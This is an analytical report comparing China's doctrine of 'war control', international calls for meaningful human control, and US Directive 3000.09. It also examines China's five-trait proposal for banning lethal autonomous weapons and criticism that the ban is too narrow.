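# Chinese, American and international doctrines of human control over force, and what each implies for military AI

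## What is being compared, and the terms it needs

Almost every government that discusses artificial intelligence (AI) in war says that humans must control the use of force, but this can mean at least three different things. In China, officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) write about "war control", which means keeping a whole conflict within political limits. Many states and humanitarian organisations call for "meaningful human control" over weapons and the attacks that soldiers carry out with them. The US Department of Defense has its own standard for weapons, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", set out in an internal order called Directive 3000.09.

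The doctrines control different things, so a careless comparison will mislead. If a Chinese chapter on limiting a war is set next to an American rule on testing a missile, Chinese officers will seem to care about politics and Americans about hardware. Much of that contrast comes from the choice of texts. Chinese diplomats have argued a position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years. American strategists have thought about escalation (a rise in a conflict's intensity, or its spread to new places and parties) since the Cold War, though the subject received little attention for a while after it ended. *Dangerous Thresholds*, by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, noted this neglect in a study that RAND, a research organisation, produced for the US Air Force. It took the subject up again for a world that includes new nuclear powers and insurgent groups. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing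 and Managing a US-China Crisis* finds weaknesses in how both governments handle a crisis.

### Conflict, attack and design

Control can apply at three levels. At the level of the conflict, political leaders and senior commanders decide whether to fight, how far to go and when to stop. At the level of the attack, a commander or operator decides whether to strike this target, now, with this weapon. At the level of system design, engineers, testers and procurement officials decide what the machine can do, often years before anyone uses it. They choose which sensor readings count as a target, how long the machine may search, what the operator sees on screen and what happens when the radio link drops.

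Control at one level does not ensure control at the others. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat in a small war correctly identifies an enemy warship and strikes it. The operator approved the strike, the strike was lawful, and every component worked as designed. If the government had been sparing that part of the enemy's fleet to keep peace talks alive, it has still lost control of the conflict. Conversely, a government can keep a war short and local while its soldiers unlawfully kill civilians.

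A fair comparison therefore pairs war control with Western work on escalation, and China's statements on weapons with meaningful human control and the American standard. It also has to cover how a limit set by top leaders comes to constrain the machine, which none of the three phrases specifies on its own.

Even within one level, vocabulary makes comparison harder. In *Managing Conflict*, Kaufman and Hartnett (2016), two analysts at the American research organisation CNA, reviewed more than two dozen PLA writings on how conflicts grow and end. They report that PLA authors tend not to use the term "escalation control" and instead write of "war control", "crisis management", "crisis control", "war situation control" and "war termination". Translators do not always distinguish these terms. The 2020 edition of the PLA's main strategy textbook has a chapter titled *zhanju kongzhi*, literally "war-situation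 control", which appears as "War Control" in at least one English table of contents. An English reader can easily mistake a chapter on steering a war already under way for the whole doctrine.

### Four kinds of text, and what each can bind

The texts differ in authority as well as subject, and law has the most authority. A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary law binds nearly everyone. A state that breaks the law of war is accountable to other states, and an individual who breaks it may face trial.

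Binding internal policy comes from inside a government, binds the people under whoever issued it, and gives outsiders no rights. One example is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The department can revise it again without asking any other country, though it must tell the defence committees of Congress within 30 days.

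China also has internal rules of this kind, but foreigners cannot read them. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, issued its first new guidelines on joint operations in about twenty years. An officer of its Joint Staff Department said they had "a commanding and binding effect" on the regulations below them. For *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, Finkelstein (2021) had to rely on 37 press articles about the guidelines, which he found superficial by design, and he expected the text to remain unpublished. The US military, by contrast, publishes many of its key doctrinal manuals. Finkelstein also notes that the PLA has no single word for "doctrine" and instead uses the terms operations regulations, operational methods and operations laws.

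The PLA still issues regulations without releasing their full text. Its new regulations on how the army develops its military theory took effect on 1 March 2026. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, reconstructs them from a press release, a spokesperson's remarks and newspaper commentary. Throughout this report, a rule may therefore exist even where the public Chinese record has none.

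Diplomatic statements are easier to find but less binding. In 2019 the states discussing autonomous weapons at the UN agreed on eleven Guiding Principles, which have no legal force. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in 2023 and 58 states had endorsed by late 2024, has none either. A government that ignores such a text faces political consequences at most. Diplomatic texts are therefore better evidence of what a state wants others to accept than of what its officers will do.

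The fourth kind is the military teaching text, and the study of war control depends heavily on one, *The Science of Military Strategy*. Two PLA institutions publish books under that title. The Academy of Military Sciences published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The PLA's National Defense University published its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and 2020. Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the U.S. National Defense University, describes the volumes as "doctrinal teaching materials" in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. Earlier editions were part of the curriculum for officers of senior colonel rank and above, and the writers probably drew on classified documents, including China's formal military strategy. The book is an authoritative study, but commanders are not required to follow it.

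It is hard to say how much the textbook shapes Chinese conduct, and specialists are not quite consistent about it. *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, warns that the textbook is "not a bible" and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge. Yet the institute's translation series, *In Their Own Words*, which published a machine translation of the 2020 edition, describes it as a "capstone document" on current strategy. The cautious description is safer, since Kaufman and Hartnett could not establish whether the principles they found in PLA writings had fully entered operational doctrine. The 2013 and 2020 editions also come from different institutions, so a difference between them may reflect different authors rather than a change in PLA thinking.

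The documents compared here state standards against which practice can be judged, but they may not describe what states do. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* that states set norms silently, through the weapons they design and how they use them, whatever they declare in public. Some scholars would therefore look for norms in practice rather than in texts.

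### Loops, weapons and software that advises

Writers on autonomy sort systems by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and stop attacks that the system starts. With the human out of the loop, a person can neither approve attacks nor watch and stop them.

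The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the categories of Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human in the loop, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, though some have a supervisor who can halt them. The distinction is who chooses the target, so certain guided missiles count as semi-autonomous because a person picked their targets, even though nobody steers them after launch. There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, though most definitions resemble the American one.

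The labels are harder to apply in the field than on paper. In March 2021 a UN panel suggested that Kargu-2 loitering munitions, Turkish-made drones that circle until they find something to strike, had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. Bode and colleagues note that it is difficult to verify which account is right. The difference may lie in a software setting, which wreckage alone would be unlikely to reveal.

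A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans for a person to approve; it does not fire anything. Much military AI is of this type, and rules about weapons can fail to cover it. Directive 3000.09, for example, covers only weapon systems. Chinese definitions may leave a similar gap. American and Chinese experts who have met in an unofficial dialogue since 2019 decided to write parallel glossaries so that each side could know what the other meant. The American one is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The Chinese one, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), defines a weapon as an instrument for directly killing enemy forces, destroying facilities or defending against attack. Its broader term, "weapons and equipment", includes gear that supports combat operations. A program that ranks targets therefore seems to be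 equipment rather than a weapon, even if much depends on its ranking.

### The law and the orders an operator works under

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, imposes several duties on whoever plans or orders an attack. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians who take no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The main written source of these duties is Additional Protocol I of 1977. China and Russia are parties to it. The United States is not, though it accepts the basic rules of distinction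 and proportionality as customary law.

Each of these duties requires something different of a machine. Distinction is partly a problem of recognition, and software's performance at recognition can be measured. Proportionality requires judging what the strike is worth to the wider plan, which a drone's camera cannot show. Precautions require that a person or a system can still stop the attack.

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state to review a new weapon before adopting it. This weapons review must determine whether the law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts the review itself and need not publish the result. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy. Learning software makes them harder because the system can change after lawyers have approved it.

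Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They may be stricter than the law but not looser. They also connect the levels of control by carrying decisions about the conflict to the person making the attack. For example, a government that wants to keep a war from spreading can forbid its pilots to fire across a certain border. For the patrol boat, someone would have had to write such a rule and get it into the boat's software in time.

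### The CCW and its consensus rule

Most diplomacy about autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. The convention provides a general framework, and its five protocols deal with particular kinds of weapon. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts since 2017.

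The CCW works by consensus, which in practice lets a single state block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, is an example. A majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who openly favours a treaty, describes how the wording changed during the last night. "Protocol" was weakened to "instrument". At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

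The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. An agreed CCW text thus shows what the most reluctant government would tolerate. A state's own working papers and speeches are better evidence of what it believes.

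### The questions put to each doctrine

Each doctrine must first specify obedience, meaning whose orders to follow. The patrol boat has an operator, a fleet commander above the operator, and political leaders above both. Their orders may conflict, or only one of them may be able to reach the boat. A doctrine written for human officers can leave vague what to do in these cases, since an officer in doubt can ask. Software needs rules for them in advance, including rules for handling an order from someone with no right to give it.

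The comparison also covers what the boat may do without a new order. It may come under fire, lose its link halfway through a task, or meet a situation covered by a permission given last week. A doctrine may let it shoot, make it wait, or allow it to stop an attack that a human has already approved. Where a doctrine requires approval, the comparison includes what the person approving must know and how long they must have to think.

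An engineer would need each answer as a specification, which is a statement precise enough to test of what the system must, may and must not do. Someone other than the operator would then have to audit it, using records and trials to check that the boat and its crew kept to the specification. If a doctrine's binding rules are secret, it is not obvious who outside the army that wrote them could carry out that audit.

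## China's doctrine of war control

The 2007 edition of the PLA's official encyclopedia defines war control as "a set of monitoring and limiting actions aimed at ..." and assigns those actions to the people who guide strategy. They try to limit whether a war begins, how it develops, its scale and intensity, and its consequences. Kaufman and Hartnett, who quote the definition in their CNA study, warn that war control is not the same as de-escalation. A state has control in this sense when events move no faster and grow no more intense than it can steer towards an outcome it wants. Keeping control often means de-escalating, but it can also mean using more force.

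The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* gives the aim of war control as to "contain crises, control the war situation, win wars, and safeguard peace", a line taken from guidance that China's leaders issued to the armed forces in 2004. Much of the debate about the doctrine is over whether its aims of winning and restraint are compatible.

These writings are mostly about troop movements, precision missiles, hotlines and press conferences, not AI. They matter for military AI because Chinese officers use them to explain, in public and at length, what they think control over force is for.

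### How the theory grew

PLA scholars began methodical work on the subject only in 1999, according to one Western study from the mid-2000s. Lonnie Henley, then the US Defense Intelligence Agency's officer for East Asia, analysed their writings in 2006 and found that they were still at an early stage in working out how to manage unwanted escalation. He expected the ideas to develop over the following decade. In 2008 the RAND researchers similarly described PLA writings up to 2005 as "undertheorized and still under development", a phrase other analysts have repeated since.

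American scholars and officials relied on those two studies for years, according to *War Control* (2017), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). *War Control* revisits the question for Chinese writings after 2010 and examines, among other things, whether PLA authors now acknowledge that an act of deterrence can cause unwanted escalation.

The theory draws partly on American work. In 2005 researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences told their colleagues to absorb the "reasonable points" of Western scholarship and build on them a theory "with Chinese characteristics". *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* (Johnston, 2016) found a relatively large body of Chinese research that more or less endorses the principles American experts developed during the Cold War, and much of that research explicitly cites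 American work as a source. Differences between Chinese and American ideas are therefore unlikely to come from Chinese researchers being unfamiliar with American thinking.

China's leaders also promoted war control. The 1993 version of the Military Strategic Guidelines, the highest level of direction the armed forces receive, already made containing war part of strategy. In 2004 Hu Jintao, then president, gave the PLA a set of "New Historic Missions" that included responding to crises and containing wars alongside winning them. The same year, his administration added the line quoted above to the guidelines. PLA writing on crises and how to control them grew quickly after that.

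The 2013 textbook, from the Academy of Military Sciences, combines these ideas under the term "effective control". It argues that wars are becoming less frequent and crises more frequent, and that a mishandled crisis can seriously damage a country's development. It therefore calls for control that begins in peacetime and continues through crisis into war, and that joins military action to political, economic, cultural and diplomatic measures under one national plan. Leaders are meant to stop trouble from spreading between fields, so that an economic quarrel does not become a political crisis and then a military one.

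Seven years later, the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020) treated the subject more procedurally. It gives officers something close to a checklist for handling a military crisis: gather information, decide what kind of crisis it is, set an aim, write a plan, adjust the plan, and end the crisis. The tone may simply be more practical because a different institution wrote it.

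### Why PLA writers think a war can be steered

The doctrine assumes that wars today are limited. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping judged that the era of total war was over and that China should prepare for "local wars", which states fight with limited means for limited ends. Every Chinese leader since has kept to the underlying judgement that peace and development are the trend of the times. The PLA writings that Kaufman and Hartnett examined cover conflict only up to local war. They do not directly address nuclear war, so they give little guidance on the case where losing control would do the most harm.

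PLA writers also argue that technology makes war easier to control. Three officers at the Shijiazhuang Army Command Academy argued in 2010 that better reconnaissance makes the battlefield more transparent, that networked command lets leaders apply limits promptly, and that precision weapons and cyber attacks make the scale of violence easier to adjust. Lieutenant General Wang Xixin, deputy commander of the Shenyang Military Region, made much the same argument in 2014 and added that a clearer picture of the battlefield prevents unauthorised fighting caused by misjudgement.

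The Shijiazhuang officers also thought that uncertainty was growing, because more forces were taking part and the battlefield was more complex. The 2013 textbook warns that high-tech operations could move so fast that they exceed their political objectives before anyone restrains them. Henley feared that PLA authors might conclude that technology "makes the world safe for war once more". Kaufman and Hartnett leave open whether a PLA that sees its own capabilities improving will become more willing to enter a conflict it believes it can manage. An officer who accepts the argument for satellites and data links could easily extend it to AI, though these authors were writing about an earlier generation of equipment.

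### From crisis to war

Kaufman and Hartnett found that PLA authors divide escalation into fairly consistent stages, and arranged these stages as a continuum from crisis through military crisis, armed conflict and local war to total war. Each stage up to local war has its own aim for control. The aims in the table come from the PLA encyclopedia, except the one for military crisis, which comes from Zhao Ziyu and Zhao Jingfang, scholars at the National Defense University's crisis management centre.

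| Stage | What marks it out | Aim of control |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Interests clash seriously, in diplomacy, trade or another non-military field | Keep it from becoming a military conflict |
| Military crisis | Armed forces take part and war becomes possible | Guide it in a favourable direction |
| Armed conflict | Small-scale, low-intensity fighting short of a state of war | Keep it from expanding into war |
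| War | Large-scale fighting for political or economic ends | Seize the initiative and win; regain it quickly when behind |

**Crisis.** Most of the work at this stage is done before a crisis begins. The PLA National Defense University text calls for several contingency plans, each written for the worst case, so that leaders can choose among them rather than improvise. It argues that even a rough plan is better than none, though the real crisis may look quite different. Staffs should rehearse with war games and computer simulations, and governments should set up hotlines with likely opponents. Intelligence staff watch for weak signals and, when they confirm that a crisis may be coming, issue a warning and send their analysis up the chain of command. The decisions are national, and diplomats and economic officials have at least as large a role in them as soldiers.

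For a military crisis, the chapter calls for a decision as early as possible, "without hesitation", followed by contact with the other side and, if necessary, a show or shift of forces. Before deciding, someone has to judge whether the crisis is an accident or a plot, and the chapter warns officers especially against treating an isolated incident as a deliberate plan. The aim must be specific about timing, quantity and quality, so that those who carry it out do not misread it. Leaders then try to control the crisis's objectives, the fields and places it touches, the means both sides use, and its intensity and pace. They should be cautious with blockades and ultimatums, which can start chain reactions or leave an opponent no way out.

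The chapter also treats law as an instrument. It tells officers to find a legal basis for their actions and to use international rules to restrain opponents. Where international law conflicts with national interests, it tells them to put national interests above everything else. The chapter calls for a command mechanism with defined responsibilities and powers, which a government may create from scratch or assemble from existing bodies, but it doesn't specify which office or rank should make the decisions.

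In **armed conflict**, which PLA writers often call "quasi-war", forces are shooting at each other, yet neither government considers itself at war. Zhao and Zhao call this stage the last juncture before a crisis becomes a war and place its decisions "at the highest level". Commanders have to limit their objectives, targets and methods, as well as where and how long they fight. General Wang wants them to communicate, build trust and seek a settlement while adjusting deployments in case the settlement fails.

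Once war has begun, the aim changes to winning it with the least harm to China's interests. PLA authors tell commanders to attack quickly and decisively, but to limit the war's objectives, targets and geographic area. They judge military success mainly by how much it helps achieve the political objective. They also advise a country not to enter a war until it is ready to win. Kaufman and Hartnett criticize this advice for covering only wars of choice. The writings they read contain no guidance on how to fight a war that begins before the country is ready.

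The doctrine also covers when to stop fighting. PLA authors prefer a quick end on favourable terms, but they allow for compromise when victory is out of reach, and some favour a settlement that preserves the interests of both sides. The 2020 chapter, which covers crises rather than wars, advises leaders not to stand down until they are sure the calm is real, to bargain over how the crisis ends, and to take care that the other side does not misjudge a gesture of goodwill.

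The encyclopedia gives the controlling role in war to those who guide strategy. Because the PLA answers to the Communist Party, these are the Party's top leaders. These writings are mostly too general to establish what a ship's captain may do before the leaders' decision reaches him. They are also vague about the boundaries between stages. A flow chart in a National Defense University teaching text marks where "hostile military activities" begin, but does not explain what makes an activity hostile.

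### The case for control from the centre

The case for war control starts from the idea that a government uses force to get something political, such as a border, a concession or the end of a threat. What it can get, and what it must sacrifice to get it, changes from day to day as allies waver, talks open or an offensive stalls. The commander at the front cannot see most of this. If he keeps fighting as hard as he can because his last order told him to, he may win the battle but ruin the settlement it was meant to secure. So the people who can see the whole situation must be able to raise, hold or lower the level of force, and forces in the field must respond.

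A navy might stop merchant ships bound for a rival's port to force the rival to negotiate. If the rival agrees to talk, the government will want every warship to ease off within hours, including one whose captain is about to board a tanker. If the talks collapse, it will want them to resume the pressure. The navy is of little use for bargaining if it can only tighten the blockade or only abandon it.

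The 2020 textbook turns this into a rule for adjusting objectives. Leaders may consider raising their objective when a crisis is going well. They should hold it steady or lower it carefully when the prospects are unclear, lower it decisively when they meet serious obstruction, and drop or change it when events have reversed so far that it is unreachable. The intensity of the response should match the objective. The chapter also states that the military "must always obey and serve political needs".

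Most Western officers would accept much of China's doctrine of war control. It is also the doctrine that deals most directly with the patrol boat whose lawful strike conflicted with its own government's aims.

Whether the centre can do all this is less certain. The Chinese scholar Zhang Tuosheng has listed crises that he considers at least partly controlled, including the Taiwan Strait crises of 1995 and 1996, the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the collision of a Chinese and an American aircraft in 2001. All of them ended without war. That is some evidence that governments can manage such crises, but they may also have ended peacefully through luck or because neither side wanted to fight. The 2020 chapter also predicts that leaders will simplify their procedures, and skip more of them, as a crisis intensifies, which would leave central direction weakest when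 mistakes would do the most harm.

### Schelling's risk and Kahn's ladder

The American economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped Cold War thinking about threats, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a government can use the risk of losing control to put pressure on an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be close to suicide. But a government can take a step that makes war somewhat more likely without choosing war, such as sending its ships into the path of the other side's or putting its forces on a higher alert, which makes mistakes more likely. The threat works because neither government fully controls the danger they then share, and the one less able to bear it gives way. Schelling compared them to climbers roped together on a slope that steepens towards a cliff, where nobody knows exactly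 where a foot will slip.

War control, by contrast, calls for leaders to keep a crisis well away from the point where they could lose control of it. The 2020 chapter does describe brinkmanship, as a type of crisis that one side creates on purpose, pushing the confrontation towards the edge of war to extract concessions while not wanting events to get out of hand. (The translation calls this "periphery control", though the Chinese word can also mean an edge or brink.) The chapter says the risk of losing control in such cases is generally rather large. Schelling would agree, and would add that brinkmanship works because of that risk.

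Elsewhere in the chapter, however, the authors come close to Schelling. They argue that the high risk of a military crisis lets the parties show their bottom lines, test each other and reach a compromise, and they cite the Cuban missile crisis, Suez and several crises over Taiwan as cases that produced a new balance. War control still differs from Schelling's approach in what a commander should want from his own forces. A weapon that nobody can call back might strengthen a threat of Schelling's kind because it makes the danger real, but under war control the inability to call it back is a defect.

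The American strategist Herman Kahn set out the best-known model of escalation in *On Escalation* (1965), a ladder of 44 rungs running from a crisis that is mostly for show to an all-out nuclear exchange. He grouped the rungs between thresholds that both sides could recognise, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. Kaufman and Hartnett avoid the word "ladder" for the Chinese stages because it would impose an American framework on Chinese terms. The Chinese scheme has far fewer stages, and PLA authors attach a different aim to each. Kahn's scheme is more useful in one respect, because he proposed where the lines between levels might lie and an opponent could at least dispute them. Outsiders have to guess which stage of the Chinese continuum the PLA thinks it is in.

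### Seizing the initiative

The main objection to the doctrine arises from that guessing. PLA writers tell commanders to seize the initiative early, and some recommend pre-emptive strikes. PLA writers also believe in a stage of armed conflict that is not yet war, during which a state may take limited military action to clarify the situation or persuade the other side to back down. Together, these ideas create a danger that the PLA will carry out a small strike meant to prevent a war, and that its opponent will mistake the strike for the start of a large attack and respond accordingly.

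Several Chinese authors come close to describing the first half of this. Liu Xiaoli, a senior colonel at the National Defense University, treats warning shots and even "damaging shots" at a foreign vessel as forms of crisis deterrence. General Wang describes a sequence that starts with deterrence, moves to sending troops into a disputed area, and ends with a military strike that drives the opponent back to negotiations. He calls this "using war to end war". The 2020 textbook likewise recommends a moderate amount of real combat where deterrence fails, so that a small battle can stop a bigger one.

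Translators usually render the Chinese term *weishe* as "deterrence". In a lecture published by the Australian Embassy in Washington, the speaker describes it as a much broader mixture of deterring, compelling and dissuading an opponent through calculated escalation. Under that definition, a state can strike to send a message and may sincerely regard the strike as restraint.

An opponent may see actions meant to control a crisis as escalation. In a PLA National Defense University teaching text on crisis management, editor Xu Hui lists embargoes, exercises, mobilisation and troop movements among the responses likely to make a crisis worse. Kaufman and Hartnett note that other PLA authors recommend many of the same actions for keeping a crisis under control, mostly without mentioning that they could escalate it.

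The temptation to profit from a crisis adds to the problem. Zhao and Zhao want leaders to prevent the escalation of "unfavorable crises", not all crises, and to turn a crisis into an opportunity to expand national interests. A section of the 2020 chapter on such opportunities praises China's decision in December 2008 to send warships to escort shipping off Somalia. It also cites the American deployments in Central Asia and the Middle East after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of carrying out long-laid plans when a crisis makes them easier. The Somali example is harmless enough, but a neighbouring government that has read the chapter may reasonably doubt that China's first aim in a crisis is to end it.

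A defender of the doctrine can answer some of this. In the 2020 chapter, "initiative" often means preparing early, getting accurate information and explaining one's case before the other side does, rather than firing first. PLA writers also balance initiative against stability and flexibility, and they advise against starting a war before the country is ready.

Later Chinese writings also pay more attention to unintended war. Analysts now distinguish inadvertent escalation, where a deliberate act crosses a line the other side cares about more than expected, from accidental escalation, where somebody hits the wrong target or misunderstands an order. Earlier Western studies had found little about either in PLA sources. In 2012, a civilian researcher at a Chinese institute wrote that patrols and reconnaissance by Asian militaries could lead to an "accidental discharge" and then to limited war.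 By 2013, the Academy of Military Sciences was warning that even a large, high-intensity war could grow out of a crisis that escaped control. The 2020 chapter includes a category for crises that neither side intended. It tells leaders to keep channels open except in extreme circumstances, because communication matters more as the danger grows.

These changes answer part of the objection, but they do much less to answer the part about China's own actions. The 2020 authors consider the risk of an accidental crisis running out of control generally rather small, and they offer no advice on how an opponent might read the small battle they recommend. Kaufman and Hartnett could not tell in 2016 whether PLA writers thought that China's own conduct might cause accidental or inadvertent escalation. *Planning for Escalation*, a study from the National Bureau of Asian Research, likewise finds little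 acknowledgement that an opponent may interpret supposedly de-escalatory acts differently. It warns that Beijing could become overconfident that its own signals are clear and that it reads American ones correctly. It also points out that the doctrine depends on preparation, and nobody knows how PLA officers would handle a situation they had not put through their elaborate evaluation beforehand.

It is unknown how much of this would happen in practice. Most of these authors describe what any military should do in a hypothetical crisis and do not name the PLA. Kaufman and Hartnett did not test the principles against China's behaviour. The objection therefore shows that following the doctrine could lead to an unwanted war, but not how likely this is.

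Analysts have since studied how the two sides would interpret each other's actions. In *China's View on Escalation and Crisis Management*, a German Marshall Fund interview, Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute discusses his study of PLA strategists, which looks at how other governments can interpret Chinese signals in a crisis. NBR recommends that Washington and Beijing identify the actions that each considers unambiguously escalatory. The Quincy Institute manual draws on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and dialogues with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. It proposes crisis guidelines that both governments would endorse, and regular links between their operational units. According to the foreword to *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (2023), leaders on both sides understand the need to agree and practise crisis communications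 in advance, but their efforts to do so have largely failed.

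## What China says about human control of weapons and AI

The officers who write about war control say little about what a single weapon may do by itself, but China's diplomats have addressed that question at the UN. Their most detailed public answer is China (2022), a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons that they sent to the CCW's expert group that July. China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

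### The five traits

China wanted the talks to cover only weapons that can kill autonomously, meaning autonomous platforms with a lethal payload. That would exclude a drone that flies and searches by itself but only gathers intelligence, because its autonomy plays no part in killing. China also opposed general bans. Its diplomats argued that making one step between spotting a target and attacking it autonomous does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a broad ban could weaken a country's legitimate defences.

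An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

| Trait | What China means by it |
|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill |
| Full autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task |
| Impossibility of termination | Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, setting or target |
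| Self-evolution | It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected |

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must be "always under human control". China defines this phrase fairly loosely to mean that people can use the weapon reliably and suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the humanitarian-law principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Each country would choose its own measures for acceptable weapons. China recommends thorough training for those who develop and use them, and "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, but does not specify how much is necessary.

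China's proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five traits. China introduces the list with "include but not limited to", which leaves it open, but the next paragraph proposes a treaty against systems "with all of the five characteristics". The official UN version, CCW GGE (2022), has the same words. Campaigners at the talks also understood the traits "as a package", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a bulletin from a disarmament group. The open list does little to widen the ban, since China names no sixth trait, and requiring a sixth would make the ban narrower still. China never declares a weapon with only four of the traits to be acceptable, but it makes no proposal about such weapons.

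### A drone with an off switch

With ∧ standing for "and", the proposed ban looks like this:

Banned = lethal ∧ fully autonomous ∧ unstoppable ∧ indiscriminate ∧ self-evolving

A statement of this form is false if any part of it is false. A hypothetical drone carries a warhead and patrols an area for vehicles. After launch, it selects and attacks targets without human involvement. It cannot distinguish an army truck from an ambulance, and after each flight it rewrites its own targeting rules in ways its designers did not foresee. An operator can still make it land by sending a signal.

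Four of the five parts are true. The third is false because the operator can stop the drone, so the proposed ban does not apply. The switch arguably also gives the operator some control, which would make the second part false too, but the ban still would not apply. If the manufacturer removes the switch, all five parts are true and the ban applies.

The drone does not belong in the "acceptable" class either, because it cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, so it falls between the two classes. Using it would still break existing humanitarian law, which forbids indiscriminate attacks. But China's proposed treaty would not stop a state from building it, and that decision would depend on the state's own weapons review.

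China also leaves open whether a switch counts if it works only while the radio link does. If an enemy jams a drone's signal, the drone still has a switch, but nobody can use it until the link returns.

Some joint test is unavoidable, because if any one trait were enough, lethality alone would outlaw every missile. States could, however, require fewer traits at once. With ∨ standing for "or", one such version would be:

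Banned = lethal ∧ fully autonomous ∧ (unstoppable ∨ indiscriminate ∨ self-evolving)

This version covers the imagined drone even with its switch, as long as a switch that nobody uses does not count as control. Reaching Critical Will describes another, simpler proposal at the 2022 talks, which would have outlawed lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, whether or not they were indiscriminate or able to evolve.

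### Whether the definition is too narrow

China had already listed the same five traits in an April 2018 position paper, so critics noticed the off-switch problem early. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA, pointed out that the definition would exclude any weapon that had a failsafe for shutting it down or could tell legitimate targets from others. She argued in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that a ban on such terms could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise every weapon it didn't cover.

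She also compared the definition with the PLA's own dictionary of military terms, which since 2011 has defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Such a weapon would operate without a human in the loop. But because it would distinguish its targets, it would lack the fourth trait, and the ban China's diplomats have proposed would not cover it.

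Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, repeats the criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He calls the line "remarkably narrow" and argues that it leaves out many systems China is developing, some of which may be unable to follow humanitarian law in a cluttered or fast-changing setting. He adds that it is harder to say which commander is responsible when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous.

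Chinese delegates do not accept that the definition is narrow, because they think somebody might really build the weapons the ban covers. Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode interviewed some of them for a study of how Chinese institutions think about humans and machines. According to an extract in an online post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the delegates they interviewed expected rapid progress to make weapons with no human oversight a reality soon, particularly in advanced countries such as the United States.

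The delegates have a precedent in China's model, the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995, before such weapons had come into wide use. A ban on a weapon that hardly exists can therefore be worth having. But the delegates' answer covers only one of the five traits. A weapon without human oversight falls outside the ban if it can tell soldiers from civilians, or if somebody can recall it, and an army has good reasons to want both. Few commanders would order a weapon that they could not stop and that might attack their own troops. So the critics are right that the ban would forbid very little that a military is likely to want. Most restrictions would have to come from the rules for acceptable weapons, which China leaves to each country.

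It is less clear that China chose the definition cynically. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) traces the ambivalence to competing practices in the economy, science, defence and diplomacy. Kania thought strategic ambiguity more likely, though the two explanations are compatible. She noted that the PLA traditionally treats international law as something to exploit, and suggested that Beijing may have wanted to pressure democracies, whose publics care more about the issue.

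### The position from 2016 to 2026

In December 2016 China told the states meeting in Geneva that it supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. In its paper of April 2018, it dropped that support and asked only for full consideration of how existing legal norms apply. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban. According to campaigners, it stressed that the ban would cover only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, so countries could still develop them. On the same day the Chinese air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms.

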